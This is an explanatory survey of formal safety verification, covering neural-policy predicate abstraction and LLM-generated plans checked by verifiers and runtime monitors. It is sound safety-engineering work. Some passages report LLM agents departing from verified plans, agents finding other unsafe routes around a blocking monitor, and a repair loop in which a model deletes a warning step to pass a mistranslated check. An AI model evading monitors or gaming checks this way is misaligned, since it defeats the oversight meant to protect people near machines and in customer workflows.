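Without a gauge, the controller has to choose its actions in advance. After it does nothing for one step, the level is either 4 or 6. Adding a unit is correct at 4 but could raise a level of 6 to 8. Removing a unit is correct at 6 but could lower a level of 4 to 2. Doing nothing again could leave the level at 3 or 7.

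Conformant Graphplan, which David Smith and Daniel Weld developed in 1998, looks for plans in this situation. It builds a separate planning graph for each possible world, meaning each possible combination of starting conditions and outcomes. The controller can't tell the worlds apart, so an action that the plan needs in one world also takes place in the others, where it must do no harm. A plan is safe only if it avoids the unsafe condition in every world. The method's weakness is the number of graphs it needs, since 20 steps with two possible outcomes each produce more than a million worlds.

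### Upper bounds on the chance of a violation

If the outcomes have known probabilities, a verifier can calculate how likely a violation is. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the calculation for a fixed policy. Let *p*ₖ(*s*) be the chance of reaching an unsafe state within *k* steps of state *s*:

- If *s* is unsafe, *p*ₖ(*s*) = 1.
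- If *s* is safe and *k* = 0, *p*ₖ(*s*) = 0.
- Otherwise, *p*ₖ(*s*) is the average of *p*ₖ₋₁ over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the flow in the tank with the broken drain is equally likely to go either way, and the policy adds a unit at level 4 and otherwise does nothing. From level 5, the chance of a violation is 0% within one step, 25% within two and 37.5% within three.

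Continuous quantities create infinitely many states, so Bacci and Parker group them into shapes such as rectangles and octagons. States in one group can have different probabilities, so the analysis stores a range for each probability. It then assumes the worst values at every step, which gives an upper bound on the real chance of a violation. The policy passes if this bound is below the acceptable risk, but a higher bound doesn't show that the policy is too dangerous.

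One test used a cruise control policy, a neural network that chooses at random between speeding up and slowing down. The car ahead drives at a constant 28 metres per second and starts 3 to 10 metres in front. The controlled car starts at 26 to 32 metres per second and must not overtake it. With octagons, the analysis took 152 minutes and showed that the chance of a violation within seven steps was at most 3.1% from any of these starting points. With rectangles, it took 176 minutes and gave a bound of 4.0%.

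These figures depend heavily on how finely the analysis divides the states. When the groups were larger and some were merged to save time, rectangles gave a bound of 62% for the same policy in 29 minutes. More general shapes did not always lower the bound. Under one configuration, octagons gave 7.8%, while template polyhedra, which are more general, gave 47%. Bacci and Parker suspect that the template polyhedra covered such large areas that they eventually overlapped the unsafe region.

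Octagons made the biggest difference in a test where a paddle had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. For the larger set of starting positions, the analysis with rectangles took 30 minutes and gave an upper bound of 63% on the chance of failure. With octagons it took 33 minutes and gave a bound of zero, which proves that the ball keeps bouncing for all 20 steps.

An upper bound alone doesn't show how far it is above the true probability of reaching the unsafe region. *ProbReach* (Shmarov and Zuliani, 2014) instead computes an interval that must contain this probability, and the user can make the interval as narrow as desired. The tool handles hybrid systems with random initial conditions. It enlarges the unsafe region by a tolerance δ, so false alarms are still possible.

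## Policies represented by neural networks

A neural network policy, such as the one in Bacci and Parker's cruise control test, takes the state as a list of numbers. It usually computes a score for each action and picks the action with the highest score. The numbers pass through layers of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before. Neurons in the hidden layers then replace any negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

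As with any policy, the verifier must check whether execution can lead from a permitted start state to an unsafe one when the network picks every action. If an action has several possible outcomes, the verifier accounts for all of them.

### One copy of the network per step

A bounded check can use the same formula for *k* steps as before, with the added condition that the action taken at each step must have the highest score in the current state. The values of the neurons change with the state, so the formula needs a separate copy of the whole network for every step.

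Each ReLU neuron adds a choice between two cases: either the weighted sum it computes is negative and its output is zero, or its output equals that sum. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each has 128 such choices, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, for a single decision. Ten steps involve 1,280 choices. A solver can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the work still grows quickly.

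In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues measured how many steps a simple bounded checker of their own could cover. They used four kinds of task:

- **Racetrack:** a car must not hit a wall.
- **Blocksworld:** the policy moves blocks between stacks, and too many blocks on the table is unsafe.
- **8-puzzle:** the policy slides tiles in a 3 × 3 grid, and certain tile positions are unsafe.
- **Transport:** a truck carries packages across a bridge and must not be overloaded on it.

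Moves in Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle can fail, and each failure raises a cost recorded for that block or tile. Some policies took these costs into account and others ignored them. For each version, Vinzent and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three networks with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. The table shows how many steps the checker covered within 12 hours and 4 GB of memory.

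| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racetrack | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Blocksworld, 6 blocks, costs considered | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, costs ignored | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle, costs ignored | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8-puzzle, costs considered | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Transport | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A zero means that the checker did not finish checking even one step. The checker was more useful for finding short violations. All three Racetrack policies can crash within three steps, and the checker found this in 37 seconds for the smallest network and just over five minutes for the largest.

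Listing every state that the policy can reach took less than a second per policy on Racetrack, which has few states. On all the other tasks, the list exceeded the tight 4 GB memory limit. A machine with more memory might have got further.

Recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one decision to the next, must be unrolled before a verifier can apply tools made for networks without memory. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes a bounded checker that Akintunde and colleagues published in 2019, which unrolls the network in one of two ways. The method with fewer variables and constraints was consistently better, but the experiments still showed problems with scaling.

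### Policy predicate abstraction

Vinzent and colleagues proposed policy predicate abstraction as an alternative. It groups states that agree on chosen conditions, called predicates, and tests whether the policy can lead from one group to another in a single step. Each test involves one decision, so it needs only one copy of the network.

Suppose a tank holds between 0 and 10 units of water and starts at 5. The action *fill* adds two units and is possible up to level 8, while *drain* removes one unit. A level of 9 or more is unsafe. The network fills at levels 0 to 5 and drains at 6 and 7. It also fills at level 8, which never occurred in training. From the starting level, the tank cycles through 5, 7 and 6 and never reaches 8, so the policy is safe.

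With the single predicate "at least 9", there are two groups, 0 to 8 and 9 to 10. To test whether filling can lead from the lower group to the upper one, the verifier asks a solver for a level *x* and a next level *x′* such that:

- *x* is between 0 and 8
- *x′* = *x* + 2
- *x′* is at least 9
- the network, given *x*, scores *fill* higher than *drain*.

The solution is *x* = 8. The starting level is in the same group as level 8, so the abstraction contains a path to the unsafe group, and the check raises a false alarm. Adding the predicates "at least 6", "at least 7" and "at least 8" splits the levels into the groups 0 to 5, 6, 7, 8, and 9 to 10. The policy never leads from the first three groups to the last two. This proves the policy safe at every horizon, although each query concerned only one step.

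The full procedure explores the groups from the start states:

1. Find every group that contains a start state.
2. For each group reached so far and each action, list the groups that the action might lead to. Simple tests fix the truth of some predicates in advance and so shorten the list.
3. Test each candidate without the network. If the action cannot lead there at all, discard it.
4. Add the network and test again, treating whole-number variables as real numbers. If there is no solution in real numbers, there is none in whole numbers.
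5. If the solution contains a fraction, such as a level of 5.4, split the query into "at most 5" and "at least 6" and solve both parts. Repeat until a whole-number solution appears or every part fails.
6. Record the steps that pass, and continue until no new group appears.

The change to real numbers in step 4 allows the use of Marabou, a solver specialised in ReLU networks. A general solver, Z3, can handle the whole-number version directly, but when Vinzent and colleagues relied on it alone, the method almost never finished. Splitting on fractions keeps the result exact, and it was only slightly slower than accepting fractional solutions and risking extra false alarms.

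The search continues after it reaches an unsafe group, because other start states may still be safe. In the 8-puzzle, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states safe. In Blocksworld, it proved all of them safe once the predicates distinguished everything except the costs. In Racetrack, grouping states did not help, because no proof succeeded until the predicates distinguished every state.

The choice of predicates strongly affects the running time. With few predicates, the groups are large and each query has to cover the network's behaviour over a wide range of inputs, while with many predicates there are too many groups. The fastest runs usually used an intermediate number of predicates. With enough predicates, verifying a policy could even be faster than verifying the whole model without one, because the policy reaches fewer states.

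In 2022, Vinzent and colleagues still chose the predicates by hand. Mazouni and colleagues criticise this because it adds considerably to the effort of testing. They also point out that the method needs the network's weights and a formal model of the task.

### Finding the predicates automatically

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates the choice of predicates with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). The verifier starts with a coarse abstraction and looks for a path to an unsafe group of states. If the path matches a real execution, the policy is unsafe. Otherwise, the verifier adds predicates that address the mismatch and tries again.

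An abstract path can fail because the actions cannot produce it, whatever the policy. It can also fail because the policy would choose a different action somewhere along it. Both happen in the tank example:

1. The only predicate is "at least 9", and the abstract path is a single *fill*. But filling from level 5 gives 7, so the path is impossible under any policy. For a fill to end at 9 or more, the level beforehand must be at least 7, so the verifier adds "at least 7".
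2. The groups are now 0 to 6, 7 to 8, and 9 to 10, and the abstract path is *fill*, *fill*. The tank could follow it, going from 5 to 7 to 9, but the network drains at level 7. The abstraction allowed the second fill because the network fills at level 8. The verifier therefore adds "at least 8" to separate the two levels. It also works out what this predicate requires one fill earlier, which gives "at least 6".
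3. No abstract path leads to the unsafe group any more, and the policy is proved safe.

Vinzent and colleagues call the separation of levels 7 and 8 "witness splitting". Their other rule, "concretization exclusion", would separate level 7 from every other level. Concretization exclusion was faster on 11 tasks, mostly easy ones, but witness splitting solved three that it could not.

In the second round, the verifier finds one concrete path for the actions and runs the network on each state along it, so the check needs no copies of the network in a formula. If the network chooses a different action in any of these states, the check can miss a violation that the same actions would cause from another start state. However, each round separates at least two states that were previously in one group, and there are finitely many states, so the method eventually finds a real violation or proves that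 there is none.

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable in which the two states differ, even if the network's decision depends on only a few of them. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues used a solver to find the variables that matter to the decision and added predicates only for those. This sometimes saved time, but no version of the method was best in every case.

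### Proofs and violations compared with nuXmv

In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues tested the automated method on the 27 policies for Blocksworld (now including a version with 4 blocks), the 8-puzzle and Transport. With witness splitting, the method proved 14 safe, found violations in 6, and ran out of time or memory on the other 7.

They compared it with nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, after translating the networks into its input language. They ran six of its methods, among them bounded model checking and a version of property-directed reachability. None proved any policy safe. But nuXmv found a violation in each of the six unsafe policies, and in three of them it was faster:

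| Unsafe policy | Neurons per layer | Steps to the violation | Witness splitting, seconds | Fastest nuXmv method, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, costs ignored | 16 | 2 | 280.5 | 16.5 |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, costs considered | 16 | 2 | 169.2 | 7.8 |
| 8-puzzle, costs considered | 16 | 4 | 8,039.2 | 811.4 |
| Transport | 16 | 1 | 1.3 | 245.7 |
| Transport | 32 | 1 | 63.7 | 1,500.1 |
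| Transport | 64 | 1 | 1.4 | 15.7 |

Concretization exclusion needed only 10 seconds for the Blocksworld policy. No violation took more than four steps, which suits bounded checking. On the Transport policy in the last row, the simple 2022 checker did not complete one step in 12 hours, while nuXmv found the violation in under 16 seconds. Much of the checker's poor results in the earlier table of depths must therefore have come from its implementation.

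The clear advantage of predicate abstraction is in proving safety. Proofs took from 8.6 seconds for 4 blocks with the smallest network to almost 12 hours for the 8-puzzle with the largest. For 4 blocks with costs considered, the time rose from about 6 minutes with 16 neurons per layer to 10 minutes with 32 and 7 hours with 64. The verifier first explored the groups that agreed with the unsafe condition on the most predicates, and it solved seven fewer tasks without this rule.

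### Policies that are safe because they stall

A network can give the highest score to an action whose preconditions fail. Execution then stops, so the policy can't reach any further unsafe states. Suppose a network controlling the faulty radiation machine has armed it and started the beam, and now scores *arm* highest and *open-door* second. Arming requires the beam to be off, so execution stops and the policy counts as safe. If the controller instead takes the highest-scoring action whose preconditions hold, it opens the door with the beam on.

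Policies often skip impossible actions because this makes learning easier. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024), in *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, call this applicability filtering and extend predicate abstraction to policies that use it. Filtering makes each query harder because, besides checking whether the chosen action scores higher than each other action, the query must also allow for the other action being impossible.

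The condition for an action to be impossible can be logically complex. In the 8-puzzle, for example, the action *left* stands for many variants, one for each tile and position, and it is impossible only if every variant has a failed precondition. If an action has eight variants with five preconditions each, listing every way for all of them to fail produces 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations. Vinzent and Hoffmann instead wrote a separate short condition for each variant, eight in total. They also removed variants that cannot apply anywhere in the current group.

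On the smallest Blocksworld task, these and other simplifications reduced verification time from 8,550 seconds to 17, compared with 5 seconds for the policy without filtering. The gap was much wider on some of the larger tasks. With 6 blocks, the smallest network and costs ignored, verification took 98 seconds without filtering and 22,756 with it. Vinzent and Hoffmann describe the performance with filtering as close to that without it, which understates the difference on these larger tasks.

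Filtering also changed some verdicts. Of the 14 policies that the 2023 method had proved safe, 8 were still safe with filtering, and verification exceeded the time or memory limit for 4. The other two, the 8-puzzle policies with 32 and 64 neurons per layer that ignored costs, were unsafe. The earlier proofs were correct for policies that may stall, but they do not guarantee that the same networks are safe with a filter.

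Vinzent and Hoffmann also made execution stop at the goal, so that violations after it no longer count. This did not change any verdict.

### From a verdict to a probability

All these checks ignore how likely an outcome is, so they count a policy as unsafe if any possible sequence of outcomes leads to a violation. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, instead check whether the probability of a violation stays below a given threshold. Unlike Bacci and Parker's method, theirs does not limit the number of steps. Where the model allows several outcomes without giving their probabilities, the method assumes the worst one.

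Refinement becomes harder because one path is usually not enough to exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the abstraction contains two paths to a violation, with probabilities of 6% and 5%, which together exceed it. Both paths may be real, but they may begin in different start states in the same group. Then no single start state has an 11% chance of a violation along these paths, and the alarm may be false. The verifier then adds predicates to separate the two start states.

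Vinzent and colleagues changed the tasks so that chance affects safety. For example, blocks drop onto the table at random, and a truck with more than one package may lose one. They ran the method on 32 combinations of task, network and filtering, aiming to narrow the range for the probability to at most 5 percentage points. It succeeded in 16 cases within 12 hours and 4 GB.

In 10 of those 16 cases, the worst-case chance of a violation was at least 95%. The lowest upper bound in any case was 19%, for 4 blocks and the largest network, after about two hours. In all four Transport cases, the bounds were still 10% and 100% when the run ended. The experiments did not test the method on a policy with a risk low enough for a safety-critical machine.

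Five established probabilistic model checkers did much worse. Only Storm finished any case, and it took 180 seconds on a case that predicate abstraction solved in under 80. None of the five was designed for neural networks, and Vinzent and colleagues had to encode each neuron in the tools' ordinary modelling languages. They found no specialised tool that accepted the same kind of problem.

### Sizes and environments within reach

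The networks in the 2026 experiments are the same size as those in 2022, with two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons each. The tasks are also variants of the same puzzles, with whole-number variables. Over those four years, researchers in this line of work automated the choice of predicates, allowed for filtering and added probabilities, but they published no proofs for larger networks. Vinzent and colleagues list continuous variables as future work.

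More tools are available for verifying single decisions. A typical test checks whether any sensor error up to a given size could make a robot's network choose *forward* when an obstacle is straight ahead. Such a test needs no model of the environment. Marzari and colleagues compare tools on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and bringing an aircraft into formation (Dubin's rejoin). They report running times rather than a maximum network size. Tools that compute bounds on the network's output handled large numbers of queries better than exact solvers did.

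Some tools map the inputs that lead to a bad decision. On a collision avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all of these inputs, while an approximate method found 90.8% of them in 12.8 seconds without including any harmless inputs. On Dubin's rejoin, the approximate method found 78.7% in 656 seconds. Engineers can use an incomplete map to see where to retrain the network, but not to prove that the remaining inputs are safe.

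In their survey's table of methods, Marzari and colleagues list only three that cover several steps. They found no standard benchmarks for such methods, so the results on Blocksworld are hard to compare with others. If a network is too large for any proof, a verifier can still simulate it many times. Mazouni and colleagues describe a method by Gros and colleagues that does this on Racetrack. The method needs a model of the task but not the network's weights, and it estimates the risk statistically.

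Exact solvers such as Marabou rely on the fact that a ReLU neuron has two cases, each with a linear formula. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also use operations that do not split into linear cases, and their decisions can depend on a long history of inputs. Marzari and colleagues list verifying transformer policies as an open problem.

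## Plans written by language models

A plan is a sequence or flowchart of actions, so a verifier can check a language model's plan with the same methods it uses for any other, without looking inside the network. Language models add a new difficulty because the plan and the safety rules are often first written in English, and someone has to translate both into formal terms before the verifier can check the plan.

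### The repair loop

Most systems of this kind use some form of the same loop. On the faulty radiation machine, it could go like this:

1. A user asks a language model for a plan that starts the beam and later lets a nurse in. The model writes "arm, beam-start, open-door".
2. A translator, often a language model too, turns the plan and the safety rule into formal terms.
3. A checker follows everything that the plan allows and finds that *open* and *on* are both true after the third action.
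4. The program sends this counterexample back to the language model, which inserts beam-stop before open-door. The checker accepts the new plan.

A plan is normally finite, so the checker can follow it to the end without a separate horizon *k*. The usual limit is on the number of repair attempts.

A fixed sequence of actions allows only one trajectory in a deterministic model, but a plan that leaves the order of some actions open or branches on information that arrives later allows many. None of the systems below checks every plan that the language model might write, so each new plan needs its own check.

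### Training on verified sequences

Replaying a single sequence of actions is fast enough to do thousands of times during training. Fan and colleagues trained language models on four planning domains: stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying objects with a two-gripper robot, and tightening nuts. A classical planner solved 1,000 problems per domain under PDDL3 safety constraints, and the validator VAL confirmed the plans. The models first learned to imitate the plans for half of the problems. They then wrote their own plans for the other half, and reinforcement learning rewarded them based on VAL's results.

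The reward was lowest for unreadable output and increased in order for safety violations, failed preconditions, missed goals and full success. A plan with a safety violation or a failed precondition received a higher reward the later its first error came, relative to the length of the known solution. If the plan's own length had been used instead, a model could have raised its score by writing shorter plans.

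The best model, with 14 billion parameters, solved 95.5% of 200 test problems, up from 1% before training. When it received the problems in English instead of PDDL, its success rate fell to 84% and safety violations rose from 0.5% to 4%.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, adapted this approach to models small enough to run on a robot's own computer. They kept a training problem only if its safety rule changed the solution, meaning that the original plan reached the goal but broke the rule, and another plan reached the goal without breaking it. To test this selection method, they trained the same model on equally large sets of plans. After training without safety rules, 17.5% of the model's plans reached the goal, and 80% of those broke a rule. After training only on problems where the rule changed the solution, 59.5% reached the goal, and 0.8% of those broke a rule.

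Models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters solved 70.5% to 76% of the test problems after further training with reinforcement learning. Two much larger models without this training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, solved 26.5% and 31%. Only 0.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans were counted as safety violations, but this is weak evidence that the model respects safety rules, because the verifier tests preconditions first and stops at the first failed check, and 73% of the plans failed on a precondition.

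Training makes unsafe plans rarer but can't rule them out, so both groups also tested their models with SafePilot, a repair loop that accepts only plans that pass the verifier. In Xu and colleagues' test, the 8-billion-parameter model produced an acceptable plan within three rounds for 77.5% of the problems, and the robot would have had no plan to run for the rest. Feedback alone was not enough when the model planned poorly. In Fan and colleagues' test, the 14-billion-parameter model with SafePilot succeeded on only 25% of problems before training and 97.5% after it.

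### Plans that leave the order open

When several robots work at once, a plan usually fixes only part of the order of tasks. In *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, Lim, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to divide assembly tasks among robots. The resulting plan is a graph in which an arrow from one task to another means the first must finish before the second starts. Tasks with no chain of arrows between them may run in either order or overlap.

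A program compiles the graph into an automaton whose states record what every robot is doing and whose events are the starts and ends of tasks. Each safety rule becomes a second automaton, like the monitor for the radiation machine's warning light. The checker then searches pairs (*x*, *q*), where *x* is a state of the plan and *q* a state of the monitor:

1. Start with both automata in their initial states.
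2. For each event possible in *x*, move the plan to its next state *x′*, and move the monitor according to what is true in *x′*.
3. If the monitor enters a violation state, report a violation.
4. Otherwise, continue from the new pair unless the search has already visited it.

The number of pairs is finite, so the search ends without a step limit and covers every order the plan allows. It runs once for each rule.

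In one example, a pin has to move before a gear does, but the plan only requires the robot to pick up the gear before moving it. The checker finds an order in which the gear moves before the pin and returns the events that lead to this violation. Making the pin's move a prerequisite of the gear's move would fix the plan.

Lim and colleagues tested three scenarios with 20 trials each and allowed up to five repairs per trial:

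| Robots, parts and rules | Rules satisfied by GPT-5 alone | Rules satisfied with checking and repair | Average repair attempts | Pairs explored | Seconds to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 2 | 50% | 92.5% | 1.8 | 170 | 0.1 |
| 3, 4 and 3 | 75.9% | 91.7% | 2.2 | 1,378 | 1.5 |
| 4, 6 and 4 | 50% | 86.3% | 3.9 | 14,618 | 25.5 |

The checker detected the remaining violations, but GPT-5 failed to repair them within five attempts, so a factory using this method would have to reject those plans. The figures count rules rather than plans, and a plan that breaks one of four rules is still unsafe. The number of pairs grew roughly tenfold with each scenario, although the largest had only four robots.

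### Movements hidden inside an action

A checker can also miss a violation because the plan is too coarse. Suppose a robot must never enter a construction area, and its plan is the single action "go to the hall". A monitor that reads only the listed actions will accept this plan, even though the navigation software may take the robot through the construction area.

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) expands each action into the movements it may cause, using a map of regions and the action's contract, which specifies the routes that the navigation software may take. The checker searches combinations of the robot's region, the monitor's state and the position in the plan. With |*V*| regions, |*Q*| monitor states and *m* actions, there are at most |*V*| × |*Q*| × (*m* + 1) combinations.

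If no permitted route breaks the rule, the checker certifies the plan. Otherwise it returns a violating route or, if the robot can be made to follow a particular path, the shortest safe one. The certificate depends on which routes the contract permits. If it permits two equally short routes and only one is safe, checking only the route the software happened to select could certify a plan that still allows the unsafe one.

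Some contracts also limit the number of steps, for example to two more than the shortest route takes. In one test case, every shortest route was safe, but allowing one extra step added an unsafe route. Raising the limit can also make a safe detour available. On ten maps with 100 regions and a hazard on a shortest route, six had a safe route when only shortest routes were allowed, and all ten did when four extra steps were allowed.

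Das and colleagues first tried 28 small cases of their own design. The expansion exposed all 12 hidden hazards and gave the expected verdict on the other 16 cases. They then combined SPINE, which writes robot plans from English instructions, with RoboGuard, which derives safety rules and checks the plans. In 2 of 14 cases, RoboGuard had the correct rule but accepted a plan whose route led through the construction area. Another 5 cases gave no verdict because the two programs used different formats for the action "inspect".

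All these tests were offline, with no physical robot. For a fixed forbidden region, deleting the region from the map and searching for a path worked as well as using the monitor in all 90 comparisons. The monitor is needed for rules that depend on history, such as one that lets the robot enter a region only after visiting a checkpoint.

### Workflows that depend on what a tool returns

Many language models act by calling software tools, and the right next step may depend on a result that isn't available when the plan is written. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) therefore have the language model write a flowchart, which they call a guarded transition system. Its states are stages of the procedure. A transition leads from one state to the next and can contain a tool call. It may also have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the transition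 can occur. The flowchart ends either in success or in a safe halt.

In their main example, an airline allows a customer to cancel a reservation within 24 hours of booking, but the agent must first confirm that none of the flights has been flown. The language model writes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate the hours since booking.
3. If the result is at most 24, go to step 4. Otherwise, halt.
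4. Cancel the reservation.

The plan omits the check for flown flights. To find the error before calling any tool, the verifier works out what must be true at each state. It describes this with a formula Σ(*s*), the symbolic state, which covers all values that the plan's variables can have on reaching *s*. If a transition from *s* has guard *g* and calls a tool, it contributes

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ∧ *Q*

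to the next state, where *Q* is the tool's postcondition, a statement of what the tool guarantees about its result. When several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their contributions with "or". At step 4, the symbolic state includes everything that the first two tools guarantee, together with the condition that the booking is at most 24 hours old.

One formula can cover every possible reservation. If a postcondition guarantees very little, the formula also covers results that the tool never returns, and this over-approximation may cause false alarms.

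Dafny, an automated program verifier, uses the symbolic states for three checks. The first, for tool contracts, is that whenever the plan calls a tool, Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* implies the tool's precondition.

The second is progress. The plan must be able to reach each of its states, and in each one, every combination of values must make at least one guard true. If the guards in step 3 were "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old.

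The third is compliance with policy, meaning rules about which calls must come before or after others. The verifier adds a step counter, a log of calls with their inputs and results, and a record of which tools' results each variable depends on, all of which exist only in the proof. Every rule must hold for the log at every end state. The airline plan fails this check because one path leads to a cancellation with no earlier check for flown flights. The verifier reports which rule was broken, and the language model can revise the plan up to eight times.

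A successful proof covers every path through the flowchart and every result that the tool contracts allow. It needs no step limit because SOTERIA rejects plans with cycles, so a workflow can't return to an earlier state and try again.

Long workflows are easier to verify in pieces. SOTERIA keeps a library of verified procedures for tasks such as cancellations and refunds, and a larger plan can use each one like a single tool with its own contract. On airline tasks, 65 of 68 planning rounds ended with a verified plan with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

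### What the runtime monitor adds

A language model also carries out the plan and by default may deviate from it. SOTERIA therefore has a monitor that blocks any proposed call that would break a rule if added to the log of the run so far. This protects the run even if the verifier never completed its proof. In a stricter mode, SOTERIA runs only fully verified plans and allows only the calls that the plan permits at its current state.

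He and colleagues tested the default mode on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tools. They compared it with four baselines. One had no safeguards, one used a language model to judge each call, and two used rule-based monitors. A run counted as a success if it completed the task without breaking any rule. The table gives the success rate of the best baseline, followed by SOTERIA's:

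| Language model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. With SOTERIA, 100% of runs followed all the rules for every model and benchmark, while no baseline exceeded 93%. The 100% result largely follows from the design, because the monitor enforces the same formal rules that He and colleagues used to count violations.

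Verifying plans did not by itself ensure that every run followed the rules. Without the monitor, 80% of GPT-5.4-mini's airline runs and 58% of Gemini 3 Flash's followed all of them. Almost all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans had passed verification in the test of the library, so most of its violations probably happened when it departed from the plan.

A monitor without a plan has a different weakness, because blocking an action doesn't give the agent an alternative. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Blocking calls also isn't enough to enforce a duty such as "read back every file after writing it". SOTERIA's verifier can require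 every successful path to include the read-back, and after a blocked call the plan shows the agent what remains to be done.

It is less clear how much of SOTERIA's success comes from the proofs, because He and colleagues did not test the monitor with an unverified plan, which might have guided the agent almost as well. When they repeated the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, SOTERIA's average success was 50.8%, against 48% for one of the rule-based monitors, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Safeguards also still reduced task completion on Toolathlon. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of those tasks without safeguards, if runs with violations count, but 18.6% with SOTERIA.

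Dantas and colleagues conclude that no existing approach combines sound and complete checking with scalability, faithful translation and no loss of usefulness. They add that runtime monitors provide guarantees only for single steps or short horizons.

### When the translation is wrong

All these checks start from formal rules and a formal plan. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for seven of their nine main claims as very low, because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The error rate could be quite different in other domains.

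A parser can't catch most of these errors, because the translations are usually well-formed. For example, the PDDL3 constraint sometime-before *on* *lit* means that the radiation machine's warning light must have been on before the beam starts. A translator that follows the English word order could easily write sometime-before *lit* *on*, which requires the beam to have been on before the light.

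The checker then accepts "arm, beam-start", because the reversed rule requires nothing if the light never comes on. It rejects the safe plan "lamp-on, arm, beam-start". If the program sends that rejection back for repair, the language model can get the plan accepted by removing lamp-on. The loop then turns a safe plan into an unsafe one even though the checker made no mistake, because a correct checker proves only that the formal plan obeys the formal rule in the formal model.

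An error in the action definitions can be just as harmful. Suppose the translator assumes that a radiation machine must have an interlock and gives open-door the precondition *off*. The checker can then correctly prove that no plan opens the door while the beam is on, but the proof applies only to a machine with a working interlock, which the hospital's machine may not have.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, measured how translation affects the verdict on a plan. GPT-4o and GPT-5 translated each plan from English into a model for NuSMV, which supports bounded model checking. Each NuSMV model has true-or-false variables for the facts and one more variable that steps through the actions in order, so the check covers a single sequence. A formula states that the plan eventually reaches its goal. For comparison, the same language models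 judged the plans directly.

| Method | No usable translation | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o alone | none needed | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 alone | none needed | 99.6% |

The formal step made both language models less accurate. Some of GPT-5's formal models passed verification without fully capturing the plan's meaning. Ramani and colleagues still prefer the formal method because a direct judgement comes with no guarantee. But the guarantee applies to the formal model that GPT-5 wrote, so this is a good reason only if someone checks GPT-5's translation of the plan. A formal model does at least give a reviewer something precise to inspect.

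The systems above that verify longer workflows rely on people for this. Lim and colleagues assume that an expert has validated every safety rule. For SOTERIA, He and colleagues had language models draft the rules, then compared the drafts with the written policies clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules in total. When they later audited the results, they still found wrong or missing rules and had to correct them. Breaking an unwritten rule doesn't count as a violation, so 100% conformance means conformance only to those 98 rules.

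Rules can be reused across tasks, which makes careful review practical, but task descriptions are harder to review because each one is new. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with a robot arm, a vision-language model derived the starting state, the goal and the safety rules from two images and a short text. The planner and the verifier both used this description, so an error in it could cause the same mistake in both.

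An easy precaution is to run the checker on a few plans whose correct verdicts are known. The reversed rule about the warning light would fail this test because the checker would accept a plan that starts the beam without warning.

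## What a correct bounded check does not guarantee

Even if the translation is correct, the solver has no bugs, and a check finds no violation within *k* steps, the machine can still break the rule at a later step. It may already be too late to prevent this.

### When a violation is already unavoidable

A reactor is at 20 degrees when its cooling pump fails. The temperature then rises by 10 degrees per step until a technician repairs the pump, which takes five steps. The safety rule requires the temperature to stay below 60 degrees.

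| Steps since the failure | Temperature | Repair steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 | 30 | 4 |
| 2 | 40 | 3 |
| 3 | 50 | 2 |
| 4 | 60 | 1 |

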